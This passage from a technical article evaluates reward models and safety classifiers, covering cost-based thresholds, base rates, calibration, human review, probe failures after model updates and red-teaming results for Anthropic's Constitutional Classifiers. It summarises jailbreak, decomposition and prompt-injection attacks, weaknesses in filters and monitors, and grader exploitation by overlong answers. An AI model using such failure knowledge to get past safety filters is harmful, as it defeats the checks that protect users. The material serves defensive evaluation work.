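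If the gold reward is itself a model and shares a blind spot with the candidates, the blind spot won't show up in either the test or the final result, and the correlation between the two will stay high. Kim and colleagues checked for this in mathematics by calculating every correlation twice, once with a strong reward model as the gold reward and once with the correctness of the answer. The two versions of $r^2$ never differed by more than 0.11, and the better designs stayed well ahead of the worst. No such check exists for open-ended chat, where the votes that Frick and colleagues collected remain the closest thing to a true reward.

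### From a cheap screen to a full run

The evidence better supports using these tests to rule out candidates than to pick the best one. The order below saves the resource-intensive stages for the few that remain.

| Stage | Cost per candidate | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pairwise accuracy in each domain | Minutes of scoring | Candidates close to guessing overall or in a domain that matters |
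| 2. Several good and bad answers per prompt, from different models | A few thousand scores | Candidates that rely on length or style |
| 3. Check of reasons, for generative reward models only | About 200 explanations to read | Candidates that are often right for the wrong reasons |
| 4. Best-of-k curve on the policy's own answers | Tens of thousands of scores | Candidates that overrate bad answers, up to the largest k tested |
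| 5. Short pilot runs | Perhaps a tenth of a full run each | Candidates that teach this policy slowly or badly |
| 6. Full run with checkpoints | A full run | Overoptimisation within the length of the run |

The test for the first two stages should use prompts from the intended training or traffic, with good and bad answers of similar length and format. For PPO, it should also include pairs in which both answers are good. A candidate that scores just below the cut-off should stay under consideration, because the most accurate reward model in these experiments was often not the best one.

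In the third stage, the tester reads only explanations of correct verdicts. If 40 per cent of them give wrong reasons, the estimate from a sample of 200 has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A sample that size is enough to distinguish RRM-32B from Qwen3-14B, which differed by 19 points on HelpSteer3, but not two candidates that differ by 5.

An operator who only needs best-of-n can stop after the fourth stage if the curve extends to the planned number of answers. Passing that stage is weaker evidence for training, because PPO can move the policy much further than best-of-n does. The pilot runs are the first stage that tests the reward model together with the training algorithm, but they can miss a decline that starts later in the full run.

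A developer who trains policies regularly can also improve the screen by recording every candidate's score at each stage before training starts and comparing the scores with the results afterwards. The comparison should include a few candidates that an early stage would have rejected, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether that stage discards good reward models.

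## Choosing a safety classifier: base rates, costs and thresholds

A filtering decision is easier to quantify than the choice of a reward model. A request is harmful or harmless, the system blocks it or lets it through, and the operator can assign a number to how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. With those numbers and the share of traffic that is harmful, the operator can calculate which of two classifiers is better and where to set its threshold.

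### Putting numbers on the decision

The calculation needs the base rate $b$, the cost of a miss $c_{\text{miss}}$, the cost of a false block $c_{\text{block}}$, and the number of items that people can review. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice, so we can set $c_{\text{block}}$ to 1. If a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks, $c_{\text{miss}}$ is then 100.

A false block causes some annoyance, support work and lost business. The harm from a miss varies far more, since instructions for a weapon can do much more damage than an insult. An operator who filters both kinds of content may need a separate threshold for each.

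The base rate should come from a random sample of the operator's own traffic, because published datasets usually overrepresent harmful content. *TWGuard* describes the 7.18 per cent share of unsafe prompts in its data as the natural rate in chatbot conversations, but a language model wrote nearly half of those unsafe prompts, and most of the rest came from an online forum. Automatic screening and human labelling found 48 unsafe prompts among the 21,012 distinct prompts in the original chatbot logs, or 0.23 per cent. The screening may have missed some, but the true rate in those logs was probably well below 7 per cent.

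### When to block

Suppose a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful. Blocking it costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{block}}$ on average, and letting it through costs $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{c_{\text{block}}}{c_{\text{block}}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block any request that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, the system should block any request whose probability of being harmful is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent, even if most of those requests are harmless.

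This rule needs a calibrated score, one that equals the actual probability of harm. An operator can find the same threshold from the curve of true against false positive rate without calibrated scores. Lowering the threshold slightly raises the true positive rate by $dT$ and the false positive rate by $dF$. It saves $b\,c_{\text{miss}}\,dT$ in misses and adds $(1-b)\,c_{\text{block}}\,dF$ in false blocks. The two amounts balance where the slope of the curve is

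$$\frac{dT}{dF}=\frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{block}}}{c_{\text{miss}}}$$

With a base rate $b$ of 0.1 per cent and a miss counted as bad as 100 false blocks, the required slope of the ROC curve is 9.99. The slope at any point is how many times more likely a harmful item is than a harmless one to get the score at that point. Multiplying it by $b/(1-b)$ gives the odds of harm at that score, so both rules give the same threshold. If the curve never reaches the required slope, the best policy is to block nothing.

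### One million requests

Suppose an operator receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and has to choose between two classifiers. Classifier A's ROC curve joins (0, 0), (0.001, 0.60) and (1, 1) with straight lines, and classifier B's curve joins (0, 0), (0.05, 0.95) and (1, 1) in the same way.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Harmful requests caught at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 600 | 19 |
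| Harmful requests missed at the corner point | 400 | 50 |
| Harmless requests blocked at the corner point | 999 | 49,950 |
| Cost if a miss costs 100 false blocks | 40,999 | 54,950 |
| Cost if a miss costs 200 false blocks | 80,999 | 59,950 |

If a miss counts as much as 100 false blocks, the best operating point for each classifier is the middle point of its curve, which is the corner. At these points, A is the better choice, even though B has a much higher AUROC. B catches 350 more harmful requests than A but blocks 48,951 more harmless ones, so B becomes the better choice once a miss counts as much as about 140 false blocks. If a miss counts less than about 53 false blocks, B is worse than no filter.

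The break-even ratio depends heavily on the base rate. If 10 per cent of requests were harmful, B would be better whenever a miss was more than 1.3 times as bad as a false block. On a test set where half the requests are harmful, B would be better even if a miss were only a fifth as bad as a false block.

Low base rates also make most blocks wrong. In this traffic, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1 per cent would block 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only 8 per cent of its blocks would be correct. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue behaviour by AI agents, makes the same calculation for its own test set, where 8.1 per cent of cases are rogue. A language-model judge caught 95.4 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 5.6 per cent, and 60 per cent of its alerts were correct. At a base rate of 0.1 per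 cent, only 1.7 per cent of the same judge's alerts would be correct.

Medical screening has the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest to find early cancerous changes in images of the esophagus, scored with 100 normal images for every abnormal one. Several of the 11 teams distinguished normal from abnormal images well overall, but for most methods only a small share of the flagged images were abnormal.

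### What common measures imply about costs

The ranking of the same two classifiers depends on the measure. The table gives F1 at the corner points, and partial AUROC as the average true positive rate over the stated range of false positive rates.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, half of the items harmful | 0.75 | 0.95 | B |
| F1, 0.1% of the items harmful | 0.46 | 0.04 | A |
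| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.95 | B |
| Partial AUROC, up to 1% | 0.57 | 0.10 | A |
| Partial AUROC, up to 10% | 0.62 | 0.71 | B |
| True positive rate at 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.02 | A |
| True positive rate at 5% | 0.62 | 0.95 | B |

F1 contains an implicit price for a miss. Its formula is equivalent to twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of harmful items plus the number of flags. Flagging one more item with a probability of harm $p$ adds $2p$ to the top on average and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises only if $p$ exceeds half its current value. An operator who sets the threshold to maximise F1 therefore behaves as if

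$$\frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{block}}}=\frac{2}{F_1}-1$$

At an F1 of 0.9, a miss lowers the score as much as 1.2 false blocks, and at an F1 of 0.5, as much as 3. The weight of a miss therefore depends on how good the classifier is, which is unrelated to how much damage a miss does.

*Partial AUROC* measures only the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate, which leaves out thresholds that no operator would use. But it still treats every false positive rate in that range as equally likely to be used. The choice of range can determine which classifier scores higher, as it does here.

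The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate suits an operator with a hard limit on false blocks. It does not reflect how harmful a miss is, so the limit can be a poor one. With B, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes sense only if a miss is about as harmful as 53 false blocks. If a miss is more harmful than that, the operator should allow more false blocks, up to a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

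*Decision curves*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006, show the result for a whole range of costs. For N items and a threshold probability $p_t$, the net benefit is

$$\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

If $p_t$ is the blocking threshold from the cost rule, $p_t/(1-p_t)$ equals $c_{\text{block}}/c_{\text{miss}}$. Net benefit is the number of harmful items caught minus the number of false blocks multiplied by this ratio, all divided by the total number of items. At a given $p_t$, ranking classifiers by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by cost. The next table gives the figures per million requests, assuming calibrated scores.

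| False blocks per miss | Threshold $p_t$ | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 550 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 580 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 590 | 451 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 595 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 599 | 900 |

Blocking nothing always has a net benefit of zero, so a classifier is worth running only where the table shows a net benefit above zero. B would block nothing in the first two rows, because its predicted probability of harm is never more than 1.9 per cent, which is below the threshold in both.

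*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) proposes weighted accuracy, a single number that ranks classifiers in the same order as their total cost. Operators can use it to predict the ranking on new traffic if they can estimate the base rate there. An operator who knows both costs gets the same ranking from the cost formula.

### Hand's criticism of AUROC

The statistician David Hand raised a deeper objection to AUROC in 2009. Scale the two costs so that they add up to 1, and let $c$ be the cost of a false block and $1-c$ the cost of a miss. If higher scores always mean a higher probability of harm, each threshold is the best one for a particular value of $c$, namely the probability of harm at that score. Now average the cost over all values of $c$, giving each value a weight equal to the share of items that receive the matching score. The average comes to

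$$2b(1-b)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

AUROC is therefore a kind of average cost, but its weights depend on the classifier's own scores. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) also notes this dependence. The relative cost of a miss depends on the application, so it should not change when an operator tests a different classifier.

In the example, 99.8 per cent of the weight for A falls on a single ratio, at which one miss is as bad as about 2,500 false blocks. For B, 95 per cent falls on a ratio of about 19,000 to 1. Comparing their AUROCs therefore means comparing A's loss under one set of priorities with B's loss under another.

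Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. According to *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), Hand advised researchers to report it twice, once with a distribution based on their own beliefs about the costs and once with a standard distribution, Beta(2,2). The standard distribution poorly suits many safety filters because it puts only 0.03 per cent of its weight on cases where a miss is more than 100 times as bad as a false block. The 2012 paper proposes a different standard distribution, with asymmetric costs when the classes are unbalanced.

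Defenders of AUROC had two replies. According to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), they rejected Hand's cost distribution as unnatural and showed that AUROC is consistent under slightly different assumptions. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) summarises the mathematical version, from Flach and colleagues. It drops the assumption that the operator picks the best threshold for each cost. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly drawn item, and every $c$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average cost is

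$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(b^2+(1-b)^2\right)+b(1-b)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

Under these assumptions, the cost distribution is the same for every classifier, and a higher AUROC always means a lower average cost. This answers the objection that AUROC is incoherent. But the assumptions describe an operator who sets the threshold without looking at the costs and thinks a miss is equally likely to cost more or less than a false alarm. Few operators of safety filters are like this, so AUROC remains a poor basis for choosing a classifier.

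### How guard models compare

"Guard model" is a common name for a safety classifier for language models. Recent benchmarks increasingly report both kinds of error, and the results show how much information a single score can leave out. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose language models and dedicated guard models on about 1,400 items from seven public datasets, half of them harmful. The table shows results for some of the general-purpose models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. The last two columns show the cost per item, measured in false blocks, calculated by applying the cost formula to Hu's error rates with a base rate of 5 per cent.

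| Model | Macro-F1 | False positive rate | Miss rate | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.863 | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.843 | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.824 | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.639 | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| No filter | – | 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

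Qwen2.5-32B has the highest macro-F1, but gpt-4.1-mini has a lower cost in both columns. Hu left gpt-4.1-mini out of the main ranking and concluded that OLMo-2-7B has the lowest cost when harmful content is rare. That comparison also omits the option of using no filter, which has a lower cost than OLMo-2-7B wherever OLMo-2-7B has a lower cost than Qwen2.5-32B. These costs are based on each model's default decisions, and a stricter threshold might reduce them. The datasets also include harmless items chosen to look harmful, so false positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

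All four dedicated guards had lower false positive rates than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 per cent. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains some of its misses.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57 per cent of them unsafe. PolyGuard-8B had the highest F1 on prompts, 91.2 per cent, with a false positive rate of 9.1 per cent and a miss rate of 9.6 per cent. About 93 per cent of its flags on this test set would be right. If 0.1 per cent of prompts were unsafe, 1 per cent of its flags would be right. The model would then be worth running only if missing one unsafe prompt did more harm than wrongly blocking about 100 safe ones.

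Wu and colleagues also found that ShieldGemma blocked far too much harmless content, whereas its false positive rate in Hu's *TWGuard* tests was below 1 per cent. The datasets, safety policies and instructions differed, and any of these could explain the contradiction. An operator therefore can't assume that a model's published error rates will hold elsewhere.

Models with similar AUROCs can also catch different shares of attacks under the same limit on false positives. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard had AUROCs of 0.913 and 0.897 on decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into less suspicious parts. With a false positive rate of at most 10 per cent, Llama Guard 4 caught 83 per cent of the attacks and Qwen3Guard 69 per cent. A 10 per cent limit is still very loose, because it would allow almost 100,000 false blocks in the earlier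 example of a million requests.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026) evaluated detectors under stricter limits in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. They trained the detectors to catch prompts that try to override a model's instructions or safety rules, then tested them on datasets not used in training. The table shows the results on the broadest of these datasets, which has 384 harmful and 384 harmless prompts.

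| Detector | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.753 | 0.854 | 33.7% | 52.2% |
| RoBERTa with hand-written rules | 0.750 | 0.867 | 45.6% | 58.8% |
| Semantic model with routing | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| Word frequencies with keyword flags | 0.563 | 0.739 | 11.0% | 27.2% |

DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned language model, had the highest macro-F1, but RoBERTa with rules caught many more attacks at 1 per cent. The semantic model, which sends uncertain prompts to another detector, beat the word-frequency model on macro-F1 and AUROC but caught no attacks at 1 per cent.

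The dataset mattered at least as much. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, caught 0.3 per cent of attacks at a 5 per cent false positive rate when the harmless prompts contained suspicious wording. On a more conventional set of injection attacks, it caught more attacks than the best detectors Akinrele and Gowda trained, at false positive rates of both 1 and 5 per cent.

These figures are rough, because 1 per cent of 384 harmless prompts allows only three false positives. A comparison in *TWGuard* has the same problem. Training on the natural mix of safe and unsafe prompts gave an F1 of 0.965 and a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent, while training on a balanced mix gave nearly the same F1, 0.962, but a false positive rate of 0.9 per cent. The test set had only 532 harmless prompts, so these rates represent one false positive and five.

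Rankings therefore change with the metric, mostly among the better candidates. A very low F1 or AUROC is still a warning, but a small lead on either is weak evidence about which classifier's errors will do less harm overall. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a language model's internal activity, recommends reporting the true positive rate for each family of attack at a strict false positive rate, because an average can hide a family that the detector misses almost entirely. It also recommends reporting the false positive rate that the chosen threshold produces on realistic harmless traffic.

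### Calibration

The blocking rule for calibrated scores is easy to misuse, because a score calibrated on one mix of items is wrong for another. If the test set's base rate was $b_{\text{test}}$, the correct odds of harm in real traffic are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-p_{\text{test}}}\cdot\frac{b/(1-b)}{b_{\text{test}}/(1-b_{\text{test}})}$$

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a balanced test set, but only 0.1 per cent of real traffic is harmful. Correcting for this base rate divides the odds of harm by 999, so a score of 0.91 means a real probability of about 1 per cent. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 100 false blocks should block traffic when the real probability of harm exceeds about 1 per cent, which means setting the score threshold at 0.91. Setting it at 0.01 would block a large amount of harmless traffic.

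Most guard models aren't well calibrated even on test data. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* measured the expected calibration error of nine guards on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, 14.4 per cent, but its error ranged from 4.4 to 33.8 per cent across datasets. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90 per cent confidence. A guard can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities. On prompts written to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 per cent but a calibration error of 34.9 per cent.

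Some safety classifiers partly classify the user's prompt when they should be classifying the reply. In one test, three Llama Guard models classified a blank reply, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 63 per cent when the prompt was safe and 16 per cent when it was unsafe.

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a number T. A T above 1 corrects overconfidence by moving scores towards 50 per cent. Hu fitted T on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half. The best values of T for the general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The gain was much smaller in the study of nine guards, which fitted T on one dataset and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average error on prompts, for example, fell only from 14.4 to 14.0 per cent.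 Temperature scaling therefore works best when T is fitted on labelled examples from the traffic that the classifier will see.

Contextual calibration needs no labels. It gives the classifier a blank text, then divides each class's probability on a prompt by that class's probability on the blank text. This lowered the average error on prompts for most guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1 per cent. WildGuard gave the blank text a 99.5 per cent chance of being safe. Its error rose because the method treated this confidence as bias, although a blank text is safe, and multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt.

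Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it leaves the curve of true against false positive rate unchanged. A classifier with poor calibration can therefore still be the best choice. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a low miss rate, since OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking but the highest miss rate. An operator who sets the threshold from error rates measured on representative traffic doesn't need calibrated scores. They become necessary when the threshold comes from the cost formula, when the base rate changes, or when the system has to decide which items people should review.

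### Human review

Suppose a review costs $c_{\text{review}}$ and the reviewer is always right. A review is worth its cost when both automatic decisions would be more costly:

$$c_{\text{review}}<\min\{p\,c_{\text{miss}},\ (1-p)\,c_{\text{block}}\}$$

Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks, and a review is as bad as 0.2 false blocks. People should then review every item with a probability of harm between 0.2 and 80 per cent. If there are too many to review, they should start with those closest to the blocking threshold of 1 per cent, where a review prevents almost one false block on average. At a probability of 50 per cent, a review prevents only half a false block on average, because the system would block the item without review and be right half of the time.

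Many systems instead send reviewers the items on which the classifier is least confident, those with predicted probabilities closest to 50 per cent. This order is right only if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Hu tested it by removing the least confident half of the items and measuring the error rate on the rest. The error rate fell from 13.6 to 4.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B, but was still 24.7 per cent for OLMo-2-7B because many of that model's errors had high confidence scores.

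Review capacity can reverse the choice between classifiers A and B. Suppose people review every request that the classifier flags, a miss still counts as 100 false blocks, and a review counts as 0.2 of a false block. A's total is then equivalent to 40,320 false blocks, from 400 misses and 1,599 reviews. B's total is 15,180, from 50 misses and 50,900 reviews, because reviewers release all the harmless requests that B would otherwise block. With capacity for only 5,000 reviews, most of B's false blocks would remain, and A would be the better choice again. At 500 reviews per working day, reviewing everything B flags would take 102 working days per million requests.

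Reviewers also make more mistakes when they are tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) studies this problem in human review of AI agents' actions and compares three levels of reviewer capacity. At each level, the least danger got through when the system sent reviewers only some of the actions rather than all of them.

### Making the choice when the costs are uncertain

Few operators can say exactly how many false blocks are as bad as one miss, but they rarely need to. In the example, they only have to decide whether the number is more or less than 140. Calculating this break-even ratio for each pair of candidates gives the people responsible for safety and for customers a specific question to discuss. The operator can rule out any classifier that is worse at every plausible ratio and, if two remain, see how much worse the outcome would be if they chose using the wrong ratio.

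Harmless test items should come from real traffic. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, 25,000 harmless requests would produce about 25 false positives, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. People need to label only the requests that at least one candidate flags, since unflagged requests can't be false positives. A random sample usually contains too few harmful items, so the operator has to collect them separately for each kind of attack. With 200 examples of one kind of attack, an estimated true positive rate of 60 per cent has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

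The operator then chooses each candidate's threshold on one half of the data and compares costs on the other half, including the cost of using no filter. The result applies only to the traffic and classifier version tested, because an update can shift the scores and attackers adapt to what gets blocked.

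## Checking a safety classifier in the system it protects

A threshold that suits one month's traffic can be wrong for the next. Users may bring new subjects or languages, an update may change the model that the classifier protects, and people who want harmful answers may learn what gets through. Operators can detect some of these changes by keeping a set of harmless prompts and rescoring it periodically. If the share of these prompts above the threshold changes, something in the system has changed. If their scores stay the same but the classifier flags a different share of live requests, the requests have changed. Deliberate evasion may not affect either share, so operators have to look for it separately.

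### New languages, subjects and styles

A classifier's refusal rate can differ even between two samples of ordinary chat. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two of Anthropic's classifier systems to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On real traffic from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, one system refused 0.073 per cent of queries and the other 0.038 per cent.

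Local ways of writing can cause much larger errors. On the 665 Taiwanese test prompts in *TWGuard*, Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 harmful prompts, or 43.6 per cent. About 69 per cent of the missed prompts used a question format from Taiwanese internet slang that looks like idle curiosity. Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, wrongly flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics, an everyday topic in Taiwan. Qwen3Guard's training data included roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts, so good coverage of a language doesn't guarantee the same for every place where people speak it.

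A classifier's performance also varies with the subject and style of the prompts. In the tests by Akinrele and Gowda, the word-frequency model that did poorly on the broadest dataset remained competitive on one whose harmless prompts contained suspicious wording. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an earlier Anthropic system that blocks chemical-weapons content. It added few refusals overall but noticeably more on harmless chemistry questions, so the refusal rate can be low on average but high for chemistry students.

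To find such groups, an operator can break down the flag rate by language and subject and have people label some of the flagged requests in each group. Misses are harder to find because, in the earlier example, only about 4 in 10,000 requests that classifier A let through were harmful. Sampling requests that scored just below the threshold usually finds more misses than sampling at random, but it overlooks harmful requests with very low scores. A second classifier of a different type can help find some of those.

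### When an update changes the protected model

Some safety classifiers are *probes*, small classifiers whose input is the language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Running a probe adds almost no computation because the model computes these numbers anyway. But updating the model changes its activations, which changes the probe's scores.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a safety probe's false positive rate changes when the language model it runs on is updated. They trained linear probes on harmful and harmless prompts and set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of the harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with a public successor, without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 tests on 16 updates, they counted a failure if the false positive rate at least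 doubled or fell by at least half.

The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, nearly all of which involved replacing a base model with its chat version. It at least doubled in two of the other nine tests, which mostly covered new releases and further training of chat models, and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the probes read the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

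| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

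In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. (The multiple in the table is slightly higher because it averages the ratios from 1,000 splits of the prompts.) AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in either direction in any of the 18 tests. In the last row, the classifier lost half its detections, and AUROC again barely changed.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if an update shifts or stretches all of them together. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. The false positive rate at threshold $T$ is then multiplied by

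$$\frac{\bar\Phi\left((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\right)}{\bar\Phi\left((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\right)}$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. If the mean goes from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, a threshold of 2.33 that used to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts now flags 13 per cent. If the scores of harmful prompts move in the same way, AUROC stays exactly the same.

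Shire and Kim tried this formula as a warning system, using stored harmless prompts and probes at many layers of the models. It detected 92 per cent of the failures and gave a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other cases. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold did about as well. A check for a large fall in AUROC, or a low value after the update, detected only 2 per cent of the failures.

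The repair was to choose a new threshold from the updated model's scores on 1,000 stored harmless prompts. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, but it didn't always restore detection. After the Mistral update in the first row, the probe caught 35 per cent of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40 per cent before the update.

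The stored set also has to be secure. When 1 per cent of it consisted of harmful prompts with very high scores, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2 per cent of harmful prompts. In another experiment, Shire and Kim altered updates to weaken detection of one category of harm. The AUROC check and the formula both missed some of these changes, but testing on a stored set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed them.

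These results cover open models with up to 9 billion parameters, and the study assumes that an operator would keep the old probe after an update. A classifier that takes only the user's text as input avoids this problem, because its scores don't depend on the protected model. One that also takes the replies could still be affected, since the new model will write different replies.

### People who search for the misses

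The miss rate on a fixed test set is an average over past inputs. An attacker changes approach after a failure and reuses whatever works, rather than sampling from those inputs at random. Even blind repetition helps the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Training a policy against a reward model creates the same problem, because the training also searches for the reward model's errors.

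Testing for this threat requires *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. The most useful results are how much effort a successful attack takes and how much harm the answers could do. Anthropic focuses on *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get detailed answers to most or all of the harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps of a harmful project. If a project needs ten answers and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being detailed enough, there is only a 0.6 per cent chance that all ten will be.

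Simon Willison objected on his blog that a partial jailbreak, which works on only some of the questions, would also reveal worrying gaps. The objection is fair when one answer can do serious damage, or when an attacker can combine several methods. Reporting how many questions each method got the model to answer, as Sharma and colleagues did, is more informative than reporting only whether anyone got it to answer them all.

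### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that language models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The table shows the main results for three versions.

| | Prototype, 2025 | Improved version, 2025 | Production version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | about 4,720 hours of red-teaming | automated attacks | about 1,736 hours of red-teaming |
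| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | – | 0 |
| Refusals | about 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points added | 0.05% of traffic |
| Added computing cost | high | 23.7% | about 1% |

The 2025 results describe two different systems, so they are easy to misread. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, but it refused too much traffic to be usable in a product. The improved version had an acceptable refusal rate and cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. However, the paper reports no human red-teaming of that version.

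Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work, adds the results of a public challenge. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants learned from an automated grader when an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic didn't update the classifiers in response to attacks.

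Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems. A serious vulnerability here is a method that gets a system to answer more than five of eight target questions at least half as well as an unguarded model. The intervals assume that discoveries are independent random events.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per million queries (95% interval) | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
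|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and reply classified together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The previous-generation system had a usable refusal rate, but testers found four universal jailbreaks against it, after an average of 27 hours of work each. The prototype's success therefore didn't carry over to a version usable in practice.

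The production version has the lowest vulnerability rate, but this is weak evidence that it is the most robust. If it were no better than the previous generation, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours is also limited evidence, because at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none would be 63 per cent.

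The result also depends on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak against the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but this overstates the improvement. The 0.38 per cent is an increase over the model's own refusals in 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and it wasn't statistically significant. The 0.05 per cent is the share of a month's traffic that the new system flagged. Compared with the previous-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent. None of these figures measures how many of the refused requests were harmless.

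The drop in compute is the clearest result because it is far too large to be chance. The 1 per cent figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the compute needed to run a smaller one.

The automated grading also had faults. Many of the best-scoring attempts against the prototype exploited it, for example with very long answers that matched many of its criteria without being very useful. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a fault in the surrounding software that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The software briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

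### Filters that miss the same things

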